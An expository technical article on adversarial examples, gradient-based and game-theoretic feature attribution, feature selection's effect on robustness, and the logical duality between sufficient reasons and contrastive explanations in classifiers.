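# Adversarial robustness and feature attribution in neural networks

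## Background: adversarial examples and attribution maps

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model's prediction changes. A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. The two ideas came from separate research on securing neural networks and on explaining them, but researchers in both fields compute much the same quantity, the derivative of a network's output with respect to its input.

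Most of the work concerns image classifiers, so the features are usually pixels. They can also be the words of a film review or the permissions an Android app requests.

### Class scores and the input gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The class with the largest score is the predicted label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels as a list of $hw$ brightness values between 0 and 1. The network computes the scores by passing the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A final step,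 the softmax, turns the raw scores (logits) into positive numbers $p_c$ that add up to one, which people treat as probabilities.

The input gradient of class $c$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ moves a little and the others stay put. Backpropagation, the same procedure that drives training, yields all $d$ entries in one backward pass through the network. For a small change $\delta$ to the input,

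$$S_c(x + \delta) \approx S_c(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The approximation is exact in a linear model, where the gradient is the list of weights, but in a deep network it holds only near $x$.

Attackers usually differentiate a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ instead of a score, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. The loss is large when the network gives $y$ a low probability $p_y$. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, the gradient is $\sum_c p_c \nabla_x S_c - \nabla_x S_y$, which is a weighted sum of the input gradients of the scores. Increasing the loss therefore means raising the other classes' scores relative to the correct class's score.

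### Adversarial examples and the norms that limit them

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case perturbations. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label the attacker chose beforehand.

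"Small" needs a measure, and the literature mostly uses one of three norms of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$:

- $L_0$ counts the features that changed, however large each change is.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. It puts no limit on how many features change.

The choice of norm greatly affects what an attack looks like. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of 1.0 could change one pixel from black to white (255 steps of brightness), 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. All three norms are proxies for human perception, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of them measures it perfectly.

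The minimal perturbation is the smallest change to an input, under a chosen norm, that changes the prediction. Its size is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie for the top score. For a two-class linear classifier with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the $L_2$ distance is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$. Deep networks have no such closed formula, so researchers bound the distance instead. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and a proof that no perturbation below some size changes the prediction gives a lower bound. Prediction robustness at radius $r$ means that the label stays the same for every input within distance $r$ of the original.

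### Attacks that follow the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up where the loss gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The reason for using the sign comes from linear models. If a score is $w \cdot x$, a perturbation $\delta$ shifts it by $w \cdot \delta$. Among all perturbations with no entry larger than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, $\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$ raises the score most, shifting it by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. This shift grows with the number of features, while the $L_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a typical pixel shifts the score by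 0.0001, and all of them together shift it by 1. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and looks at the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

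where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. Under an $L_\infty$ limit this projection is simple clipping: any feature that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value returns to the edge of its range. The attacker typically starts from a random point inside the limit, runs the loop several times from different starts, and keeps the result with the highest loss.

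Both attacks work within a fixed perturbation budget. An attacker can instead approximate a minimal perturbation by including the size of the change in the objective to be minimised. In the earliest attack on image networks, Szegedy and colleagues minimised $c\,\|x' - x\|_2^2$ plus a loss that is low when the network outputs the target label. They used an outer search over the constant $c$ to look for the closest image that still fooled the network.

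### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{B}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and the expectation runs over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. In practice each training step runs PGD on a batch of examples against the current parameters, then updates those parameters using the loss at the perturbed inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss after one fast gradient sign step, which amounts to a cruder guess at the inner maximum.

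If the true inner maximum were small for every input, no allowed perturbation could fool the model. But PGD only finds a candidate for that maximum. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that, for a defence of this kind, one can report at most that a specific attack failed.

Randomised smoothing gives a proof instead. It takes any base classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, that returns the label $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

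$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose that $f$ assigns the top class to the noisy copies with probability at least $p_A$, and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ then keeps its label for every perturbation of $L_2$ length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

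where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius comes to about 0.64. The two-class proof looks for the least favourable base classifier that fits the known probability. This turns out to be a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to the perturbation, so a radius that is safe for it is safe for every other classifier too. Nothing in the argument depends on the architecture of $f$.

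The probabilities have no exact formula when $f$ is a neural network, so the defender estimates them from many noisy copies, and the certificate holds with a high probability chosen in advance. A larger noise level $\sigma$ allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. Some work averages class scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) writes the smoothed classifier this way, as $\mathbb{E}[F(x + \eta)]$, where $F$ is the vector of class scores after the softmax. This is the same as blurring the score function with a Gaussian.

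### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The norm and the budget define the allowed changes. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the parameters, and so can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. To work around the missing gradients, a black-box attacker can train a substitute model to imitate the target, attack the substitute, and submit the result to the target. Any attack computed on one model and used against another is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks can work because models with different architectures often misclassify the same adversarial example.

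An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Adaptive attacks matter because of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to attackers (for example, close to zero or very noisy) without removing the adversarial examples. A standard gradient attack then fails, and the model looks robust. A transfer attack can still succeed because it uses gradients from a different model.

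### Attribution methods

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) defines the explanation of a prediction as a vector $(r_1, \dots, r_d)$ giving the relevance of each input dimension. An attribution map is this vector arranged in the shape of the input, usually as a heatmap. Like attacks, explanation methods can be white-box, using the network's parameters, or black-box, needing only its outputs.

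The simplest white-box method is the saliency map, which is based on the input gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the gradient's absolute value, $|\partial S_c / \partial x_i|$, and for colour images keep the largest value across the three channels. They interpret a high value as marking a pixel that needs little change to affect the class score a lot. An attacker could use the same gradient to change the input, whereas an explainer leaves the input alone and reads the gradient as a description of the prediction. The fast gradient sign method uses the sign of each derivative and ignores its size, while the saliency map keeps only the size. Whether a rate of change is the right description of why a network chose a label is a separate question.

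Raw gradient maps of ordinary networks tend to look noisy, more so than those of adversarially trained networks. SmoothGrad, the attribution counterpart of randomised smoothing, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the input. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) includes it in a tutorial on gradient methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that if the maps use signed derivatives, their average is exactly the gradient of the Gaussian-smoothed score.

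Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Like the saliency map, it uses the slope at only one point, so it can miss a feature's effect where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so both methods give the only feature a score of zero, although moving it from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output.

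Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, sums input gradients along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big) \, d\alpha.$$

The baseline, such as a black image or a zero vector for text, represents the absence of a signal. In the example above, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral.

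Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the integrand summed over features is the rate at which the score changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Gradient times input is complete (with a zero baseline) for linear models, the only case Sarpong and Commey allow. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved equivalences in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that imply it is also complete for ReLU networks without biases. In these networks, doubling the input doubles every score, so $\sum_i x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i = S_c(x)$.

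Many methods satisfy completeness, because any smooth path from baseline to input gives scores with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues used further axioms to argue that the straight path is the natural choice. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives corrected versions.

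Leave-one-out needs no gradients. It sets one feature to zero, or to another reference value, and records how far the score falls: $S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$. For images, a common variant called occlusion covers a whole patch at a time. It goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes many features at once. LIME switches off random subsets of words or image regions, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and weights the copies by their closeness to the original. It then fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the results and uses those coefficients as the attribution scores.

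*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Let $v(T)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $T$ are present. The attribution for feature $i$ is the average of $v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)$ over all orderings of the $d$ features, where $T$ is the set of features that come before $i$. The exact calculation needs up to $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, so practical versions estimate the average from a sample. One of them, KernelSHAP, fits a regression like LIME's with a particular choice of weights.

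Grad-CAM attributes a class score to regions of an image. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of a network's last convolutional layer, each a coarse grid showing where some learned pattern occurs, and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k a_k A^k)$. The weight $a_k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to $A^k$, averaged over the grid.

The toy score $S(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ shows how far the definitions can diverge. Its output rises from 0 at a zero baseline to 3 at the input $(3, 1)$.

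| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| SHAP (exact Shapley value) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The input gradient ranks $x_2$ first because a small change to $x_2$ changes the output by three times as much. Leave-one-out gives each feature a score equal to the full output, because removing either one makes the product zero. Integrated Gradients scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline moves to $(3, 0)$, $x_1$ gets a score of 0 and $x_2$ gets a score of 3, because only $x_2$ changes along the path.

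## Three questions about which features matter

Asking which features matter can mean asking any of three questions. An attacker looking for a minimal perturbation asks which features of one input to change so that the prediction changes. Someone reading an attribution map asks which features of that input produced the prediction. Someone doing feature selection asks which features are useful across a whole dataset, usually before a final model exists. Each answer is a list of features, so the three are easy to confuse.

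Warnecke and colleagues compared explanation methods on malware detectors and other security systems, and added an appendix distinguishing explanation from adversarial attacks and feature selection. They grant that the techniques look alike, because all of them analyse the prediction function, but call the objectives "fundamentally different". A perturbation $\delta$ with $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$ encodes which features someone would have to modify to change the label. In their view it does not explain why $x$ got its label, so attack algorithms are not enough to compute reasonable explanations. Other researchers have nevertheless proposed using perturbations as explanations. Warnecke and colleagues also argue that feature selection cannot directly explain what one network decided, because it chooses features independently of any particular learning model, even though those features often capture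 real characteristics of the data.

They do acknowledge one overlap, the input gradient that saliency maps share with some attacks. A small example shows how far it goes.

### One linear model, several answers

Take a two-class model with the score

$$S(x) = 4x_1 + 1x_2 + 0x_3 - 1,$$

where a positive score means the positive class. At the input $(0.1, 2, 5)$ the score is $0.4 + 2 + 0 - 1 = 1.4$.

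Gradient times input gives the features scores of 0.4, 2.0 and 0. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives the same scores, because a linear model's slope is constant along the path. The scores add up to 2.4, the rise in the model's output from $-1$ at the baseline to 1.4 at the input. Feature $x_2$ accounts for five sixths of that rise, so it matters most by this measure.

For the attacker, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, give the smallest Euclidean change that takes an input to the boundary of a linear classifier with weights $w$:

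$$\delta = -S(x)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2^2} = -1.4 \cdot \frac{(4, 1, 0)}{17} \approx (-0.33, -0.08, 0).$$

Any slightly longer step in the same direction changes the label. Now $x_1$ matters most, accounting for four times as much of the change as $x_2$. The two answers are compatible because $x_1$ has a steep slope but a value of only 0.1. It contributed little to the score, but changing it lowers the score more than an equal change to any other feature.

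The perturbation also depends on the norm. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, changing both $x_1$ and $x_2$ by $1.4/(4+1) = 0.28$ is enough to reach the boundary. Under an $L_1$ limit, which restricts the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest sufficient perturbation changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight, so $x_1$ alone moves by $1.4/4 = 0.35$. In each case the distance to the boundary is $|S(x)|$ divided by a measure of the weights called the dual norm: the sum of their absolute values for $L_\infty$ attacks, their Euclidean length for $L_2$ attacks and the largest absolute weight for $L_1$ attacks.

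Restrictions on the input can also change the minimal perturbation. If the features are frequencies that cannot fall below zero, $x_1$ can drop by only 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.4. The remaining 1.0 has to come from $x_2$, so the minimal perturbation becomes $(-0.1, -1.0, 0)$ and the attacker has to change $x_2$ most. The attribution scores stay the same throughout because they don't depend on the norm or the permitted changes.

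Suppose $x_3$ equals 5 for every positive example in the dataset and 0 for every negative one. A selection method that ranks features by how well they predict the label will put $x_3$ first. The model does not use $x_3$, perhaps because its developers trained it before anyone recorded that feature.

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 | 1 | 0 | $x_1$ |
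| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 | $x_2$ |
| Minimal $L_2$ perturbation | −0.33 | −0.08 | 0 | $x_1$ |
| Minimal $L_\infty$ perturbation | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ tie |
| Minimal $L_1$ perturbation | −0.35 | 0 | 0 | $x_1$ |
| Selection by association with the label | – | – | keep | $x_3$ |

The first row complicates the appendix's distinction. The minimal $L_2$ perturbation is the input gradient multiplied by $-1.4/17$, so a saliency map, which Warnecke and colleagues count as an explanation, ranks the features exactly as this attacker would. The rows differ in whether they measure sensitivity (how fast the score would change) or contribution (how much of the present score a feature accounts for). The input gradient measures sensitivity whether it is used to attack the model or to explain it.

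In a deep network, the match holds only approximately. *DeepFool* (2015) describes an attack for multi-class linear models that computes the distance to the boundary with each rival class and steps to the nearest one. When the boundaries are curved, the attack replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the step, and repeats. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that DeepFool produces smaller perturbations than the fast gradient sign method. Because the later steps use gradients at other points, the final perturbation may not align with the saliency map at the original input.

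### Does feature selection depend on the model?

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) lists three aims: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process that generated the data. Understanding that process is different from explaining a network, because the network may have learned something else.

Whether selection is independent of the model, as Warnecke and colleagues have it, depends on the method. *SelectArena* (2026), a recent benchmark, still starts from the traditional three categories:

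- Filter methods score features without consulting the model. A common score is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label.
- Wrapper methods train the classifier on many candidate subsets and keep the subset that performs best. Forward selection begins with no features and adds one at a time, while backward elimination begins with all of them and removes one at a time.
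- Embedded methods select during training. The lasso, the best-known example, adds $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$ to the training loss, which drives many weights to exactly zero.

Of the three categories, the claim of independence is true only for filters. The categories are also somewhat loose. *SelectArena* notes that a linear model with a cap on its number of features could count as any of the three, depending on how the programmer implements it.

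Embedded selection also works inside neural networks. LassoNet gives each input feature a direct linear connection to the output, and allows the feature into the hidden layers only while that linear connection is active. When the penalty drives a feature's linear weights to zero, the feature drops out of the whole network. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, add a form of adversarial training. For each training example they compute a perturbation of length $\rho$ along the gradient of the loss,

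$$r = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2},$$

and train on a weighted mix of the loss at $x$ and the loss at $x + r$. They reason that features which predict the label only through accidental correlations may be more sensitive to small worst-case changes, so that training will tend to prune them. Here the model's own gradients help to determine which features survive, so this selection is anything but independent of the model.

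The evidence that it helps is weaker. On a lung cancer screening dataset, test accuracy was 5.3% higher than with plain LassoNet, but the dataset has only 87 samples. A fifth of them are in the test set, so a single sample changes accuracy by nearly six percentage points. On ColoredMNIST, a set of digits whose colours are misleading clues to the label, robustness to a shift in the data improved by 4.4% and the selected subset of features became 6.3% more reproducible, but none of these figures measures resistance to an attacker.

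The original claim partly holds even for wrappers. A wrapper run on the data of the worked example would probably also choose $x_3$, because it retrains the classifier for every subset and a retrained classifier can use $x_3$. Its choice depends on the learning algorithm, not on the finished model with weights 4, 1 and 0. Recursive feature elimination, which starts from a trained model and removes the features that model relies on least, would discard $x_3$ first if it started from that finished model.

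A firmer difference is that selection returns one subset for a whole dataset, whereas a perturbation or an attribution map is specific to one input. For the same linear model at the input $(2, 0.1, 5)$, gradient times input gives scores of 8, 0.1 and 0, so $x_1$ now scores far higher than $x_2$.

### Global attribution

Some attributions do describe a model over a whole dataset. SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced, divides up the model's predictive power. For a set of features $T$, let $f_T(x_T) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T]$ be the model's average output when only the features in $T$ are known, and let $f_\varnothing$ be its average output over the whole dataset. The predictive power of $T$ is the resulting reduction in expected loss:

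$$v_f(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_T(X_T), Y)\big].$$

A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value, computed as in SHAP but with $v_f$ in place of the model's output. The values add up to the model's total predictive power. Computing SHAP values for the loss on every input and averaging them gives the same numbers but is slower.

SAGE therefore shares features of both single-input attribution and feature selection. Like an attribution, it explains one fixed model, but like feature selection, it is concerned with how much each feature helps predict the true label across a dataset. Covert and colleagues also define a "universal" predictive power, which replaces $f$ with the best possible model for each feature set. If $f$ is optimal and the loss is cross-entropy, the predictive power measured with $f$ equals the universal one, and each SAGE value is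 a weighted average of conditional mutual information. In that case, a global attribution measures much the same thing as an information-based filter.

With an imperfect model they can differ, and $x_3$ introduces a complication. The model ignores $x_3$, but $x_3$ determines the label, so knowing it helps predict the model's score as long as the score has some relation to the label. The conditional average $f_T$ uses this information, so $x_3$ gets credit. Covert and colleagues accept this and say it may sometimes be desirable. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats it as a failure to meet a minimal axiom. The practical version of SAGE mostly avoids the dispute because it fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, which gives $x_3$ zero credit.

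Sarpong and Commey warn that keeping the features with the highest SAGE values is a separate modelling decision from computing those values. They cite counterexamples showing that the Shapley axioms alone do not make a score suitable for choosing subsets. In a simple case, two identical copies of a strong feature get equal SAGE values, so a rule that keeps the top scorers may keep both even though the second copy adds nothing. Removing one feature at a time and retraining has the opposite flaw, because it makes both copies look worthless.

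### What dropping features does to robustness

There are practical reasons to build spam filters and malware detectors that use few features, but security researchers found early on that feature selection can make them easier to evade. Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier results showing this in a paper that first appeared in 2015. A spam filter with a smaller dictionary may be just as accurate on ordinary email, but a spammer needs to change fewer words to get past it.

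Redundancy explains part of this. Suppose four copies of $x_1$, each with the value 0.1 and a weight of 1, replace the single $x_1$ in the worked example. The score is still 1.4. If an attack is measured by its total change across all features, the attacker needed 0.35 before and now needs 1.4, because no feature has a weight above 1. A selection method would treat three of the copies as redundant. If they were removed and the remaining copy regained its weight of 4, a total change of 0.35 would be enough again.

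Zhang and colleagues proposed to choose a subset $\theta$ of a given size that maximises

$$G(\theta) + \lambda\, S(\theta),$$

where $G$ is the classifier's accuracy without attacks, $S$ is the average size of the smallest change that lets a malicious sample evade detection, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. Their method is a wrapper that simulates attacks on every candidate subset. They first tested it on spam, with a linear classifier and a dictionary of 500 words. Under attack, the method detected significantly more spam than ordinary forward selection at all four subset sizes they plotted (100 to 400 words), with no significant loss when there was no attack. It did not make the filter safe. An attacker who knew the selected words, but had to train a substitute classifier on only 500 emails, could still evade detection almost surely by changing up to 20 words.

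A second test used malicious PDF files, where an attacker can easily add keywords but cannot easily remove them. The new method usually did better, though few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had perfect knowledge. The method mainly selected keywords that were more frequent in malicious files, which makes sense because an attacker cannot easily remove them.

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that the total size of the perturbation is an unfair way to compare models with different numbers of features, so they divided the minimal $L_p$ distance by $d^{1/p}$, where $d$ is the number of features. They then used a lasso penalty to cut a classifier of handwritten 7s and 9s from 784 pixels to 10. The normalised distance rose by a factor of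 4 for $L_1$ attacks, 7 for $L_2$ and 10 for $L_\infty$, while accuracy fell by about 4.5%.

Much of the reported gain depends on the normalisation. For $L_2$ attacks, going from 784 features to 10 shrinks the divisor by a factor of $\sqrt{78.4} \approx 8.9$, which is more than the whole reported gain, and the raw distance fell slightly. For $L_1$ attacks, the raw distance fell to a third, but the reported figures are inconsistent, since a third of the distance over a divisor 78 times smaller would be a gain of about 26. Only the $L_\infty$ gain needs no normalisation. Bao and colleagues defend their measure by showing that adversarial inputs are statistically more different from genuine ones when fewer features remain, which could help a detector. That is a fair point where a detector is in place, but a spammer who wants to change as few words as possible cares about the raw count.

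The dual norms from the worked example explain most of the disagreement. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) draw on robust optimisation results showing that the best penalty on the weights is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. Against $L_\infty$ attacks, that penalty is the sum of the absolute weights (the lasso penalty), so sparse weights are a good defence. Against an attacker who changes a few features a lot, it is the largest absolute weight. Penalising the largest weight spreads the weights evenly and leaves few or none at zero, the reverse of feature selection. In their tests on spam and PDF malware, where changing few features is the realistic attack, the classifier with this penalty was the most secure. They also proposed a blend of the two penalties that gives up some security for sparsity.

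For $L_\infty$ attacks the link is close enough that adversarial training itself selects features. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that the worst-case squared error on one example is

$$\big(|y - x \cdot \beta| + \delta \|\beta\|_1\big)^2,$$

where $\beta$ is the list of coefficients and $\delta$ the largest change allowed to any feature. The extra term is the absolute sum of the coefficients, as in the lasso. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable coefficients. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) adds a limit to this: ordinary adversarial training does not reliably find the right variables even as the data grow, although an adaptive version does.

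These results concern linear models and attacks on individual inputs. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, tested a wider range of classifiers, including decision trees, random forests and a neural network, on a malware dataset with more than 260 features. Their attacks corrupted the training data or added one fixed number to every feature of every test input. No feature-reduction method helped in all cases. Selecting features by mutual information, or by how much shuffling a feature's values lowers performance, usually reduced the damage. Recursive feature elimination and principal component analysis (which combines the old features into new ones) often increased it when the attack altered the test inputs. The study measured how much an attack lowered performance relative to the clean result, so a method can look good partly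 by lowering the clean result. It also did not test attacks that fit the perturbation to each input, as gradient methods do.

A selection method can also be stable without being robust. Stable methods choose nearly the same subset when the training data change a little. *Robusta* (2021) found that such a method selected features consistently but led to poor robustness against adversarial attacks, because it did not measure how easily an attacker could exploit each feature. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) scores each feature separately for importance and for robustness to perturbation, then adds the two scores.

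Causal feature selection is another attempt to find trustworthy features. Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, survey methods that look for the label's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, the remaining features carry no further information about the label. In a hiring model, for example, such a method might keep an applicant's skills and drop the prestige of their university, which is only correlated with those skills. The survey concludes that causal selection has so far been used to explain why adversarial attacks exist, and that its use in building robust models still needs exploring. Given the definition of a Markov blanket, a possible difficulty is that it includes effects of the label, which attackers can often change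 easily. For example, the word "cheap" appears in an email because the email is spam, but a spammer can write "che4p" instead.

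## The exact logical relation between explanations and adversarial examples

Attribution scores and minimal perturbations agree in some cases but not others, even for a linear model with three features. The relation is much simpler when an explanation is a set of features instead of a list of scores. Formal explainability, which uses logic and automated proof to analyse machine learning models, defines two kinds of feature set, and a theorem links them to adversarial examples for every classifier.

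### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Write $f(x)$ for the label of an input $x$. A set of features $R$ is sufficient if holding those features at their current values fixes the label, whatever values the others take:

$$x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in R \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x') = f(x), \quad \text{for every input } x'.$$

A sufficient reason is a minimal sufficient set, so releasing any one of its features allows the label to change. It explains why the input got its label. Many papers call it an abductive explanation.

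A contrastive explanation shows why the input $x$ did not get some other label. A set of features $C$ can change the label if some input $x'$ has a different label and agrees with $x$ on every feature outside $C$. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of this kind, meaning that no proper subset of it can change the label.

Even if no feature can be removed from a sufficient reason, another sufficient reason may have fewer features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an input for which features 2 and 3 together form one sufficient reason and feature 1 alone forms another.

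*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three real-valued features. The label is 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \geq x_2 + x_3$, and 0 otherwise. The input $(1, 1, 1)$ gets label 1. Changing any one feature can change the label. Setting $x_1$ to 0 breaks the first condition, and setting either $x_2$ or $x_3$ to 4 breaks the second, because $x_2 + x_3$ becomes 5 while $4x_1$ is still 4. So the contrastive explanations are {1}, {2} and {3}, and the only sufficient reason is {1, 2, 3}.

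### Why either collection determines the other

A hitting set of a collection shares at least one feature with every set in it. The theorem is that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, where minimal again means with no feature to spare. The proof takes four steps:

1. A set $R$ is sufficient exactly when the features outside $R$ cannot change the label. Both statements mean that no input agrees with $x$ on $R$ and has a different label.
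2. If a set can change the label, so can any larger set, because the extra features can simply stay as they are. The features outside $R$ can therefore change the label exactly when they include a complete contrastive explanation.
3. So $R$ is sufficient exactly when no contrastive explanation lies entirely outside it. In other words, $R$ is a hitting set of the contrastive explanations.
4. Since the sufficient sets and the hitting sets are the same sets, the minimal ones are the same too.

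Conversely, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. Changing the features in a set $C$ can change the label exactly when the features outside $C$ are not sufficient to fix it. This is the case when they contain no complete sufficient reason, which means that $C$ shares a feature with every sufficient reason. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces this duality to Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

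Let $D$ be the set of features that an adversarial example changes. Changing the features in $D$ can change the label, so removing the unnecessary ones, one at a time, leaves a contrastive explanation contained in $D$. Conversely, for every contrastive explanation, there is an input that differs from $x$ on exactly those features and has a different label. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that a contrastive explanation with $k$ features guarantees an adversarial example at distance $k$ in the $L_0$ norm, which counts changed features. The smallest contrastive explanation therefore has exactly as many features as the minimal $L_0$ perturbation changes. Sufficient reasons also matter for defense, because an attacker who cannot change any feature in one cannot change the label.

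### Adding a distance limit

Without a distance limit, these definitions allow a feature to take any value, whereas adversarial examples stay close to the original input. Huang and Marques-Silva remove this difference by restricting both definitions to inputs with $\|x' - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon$. The same proof works because keeping extra features at their original values does not increase the distance.

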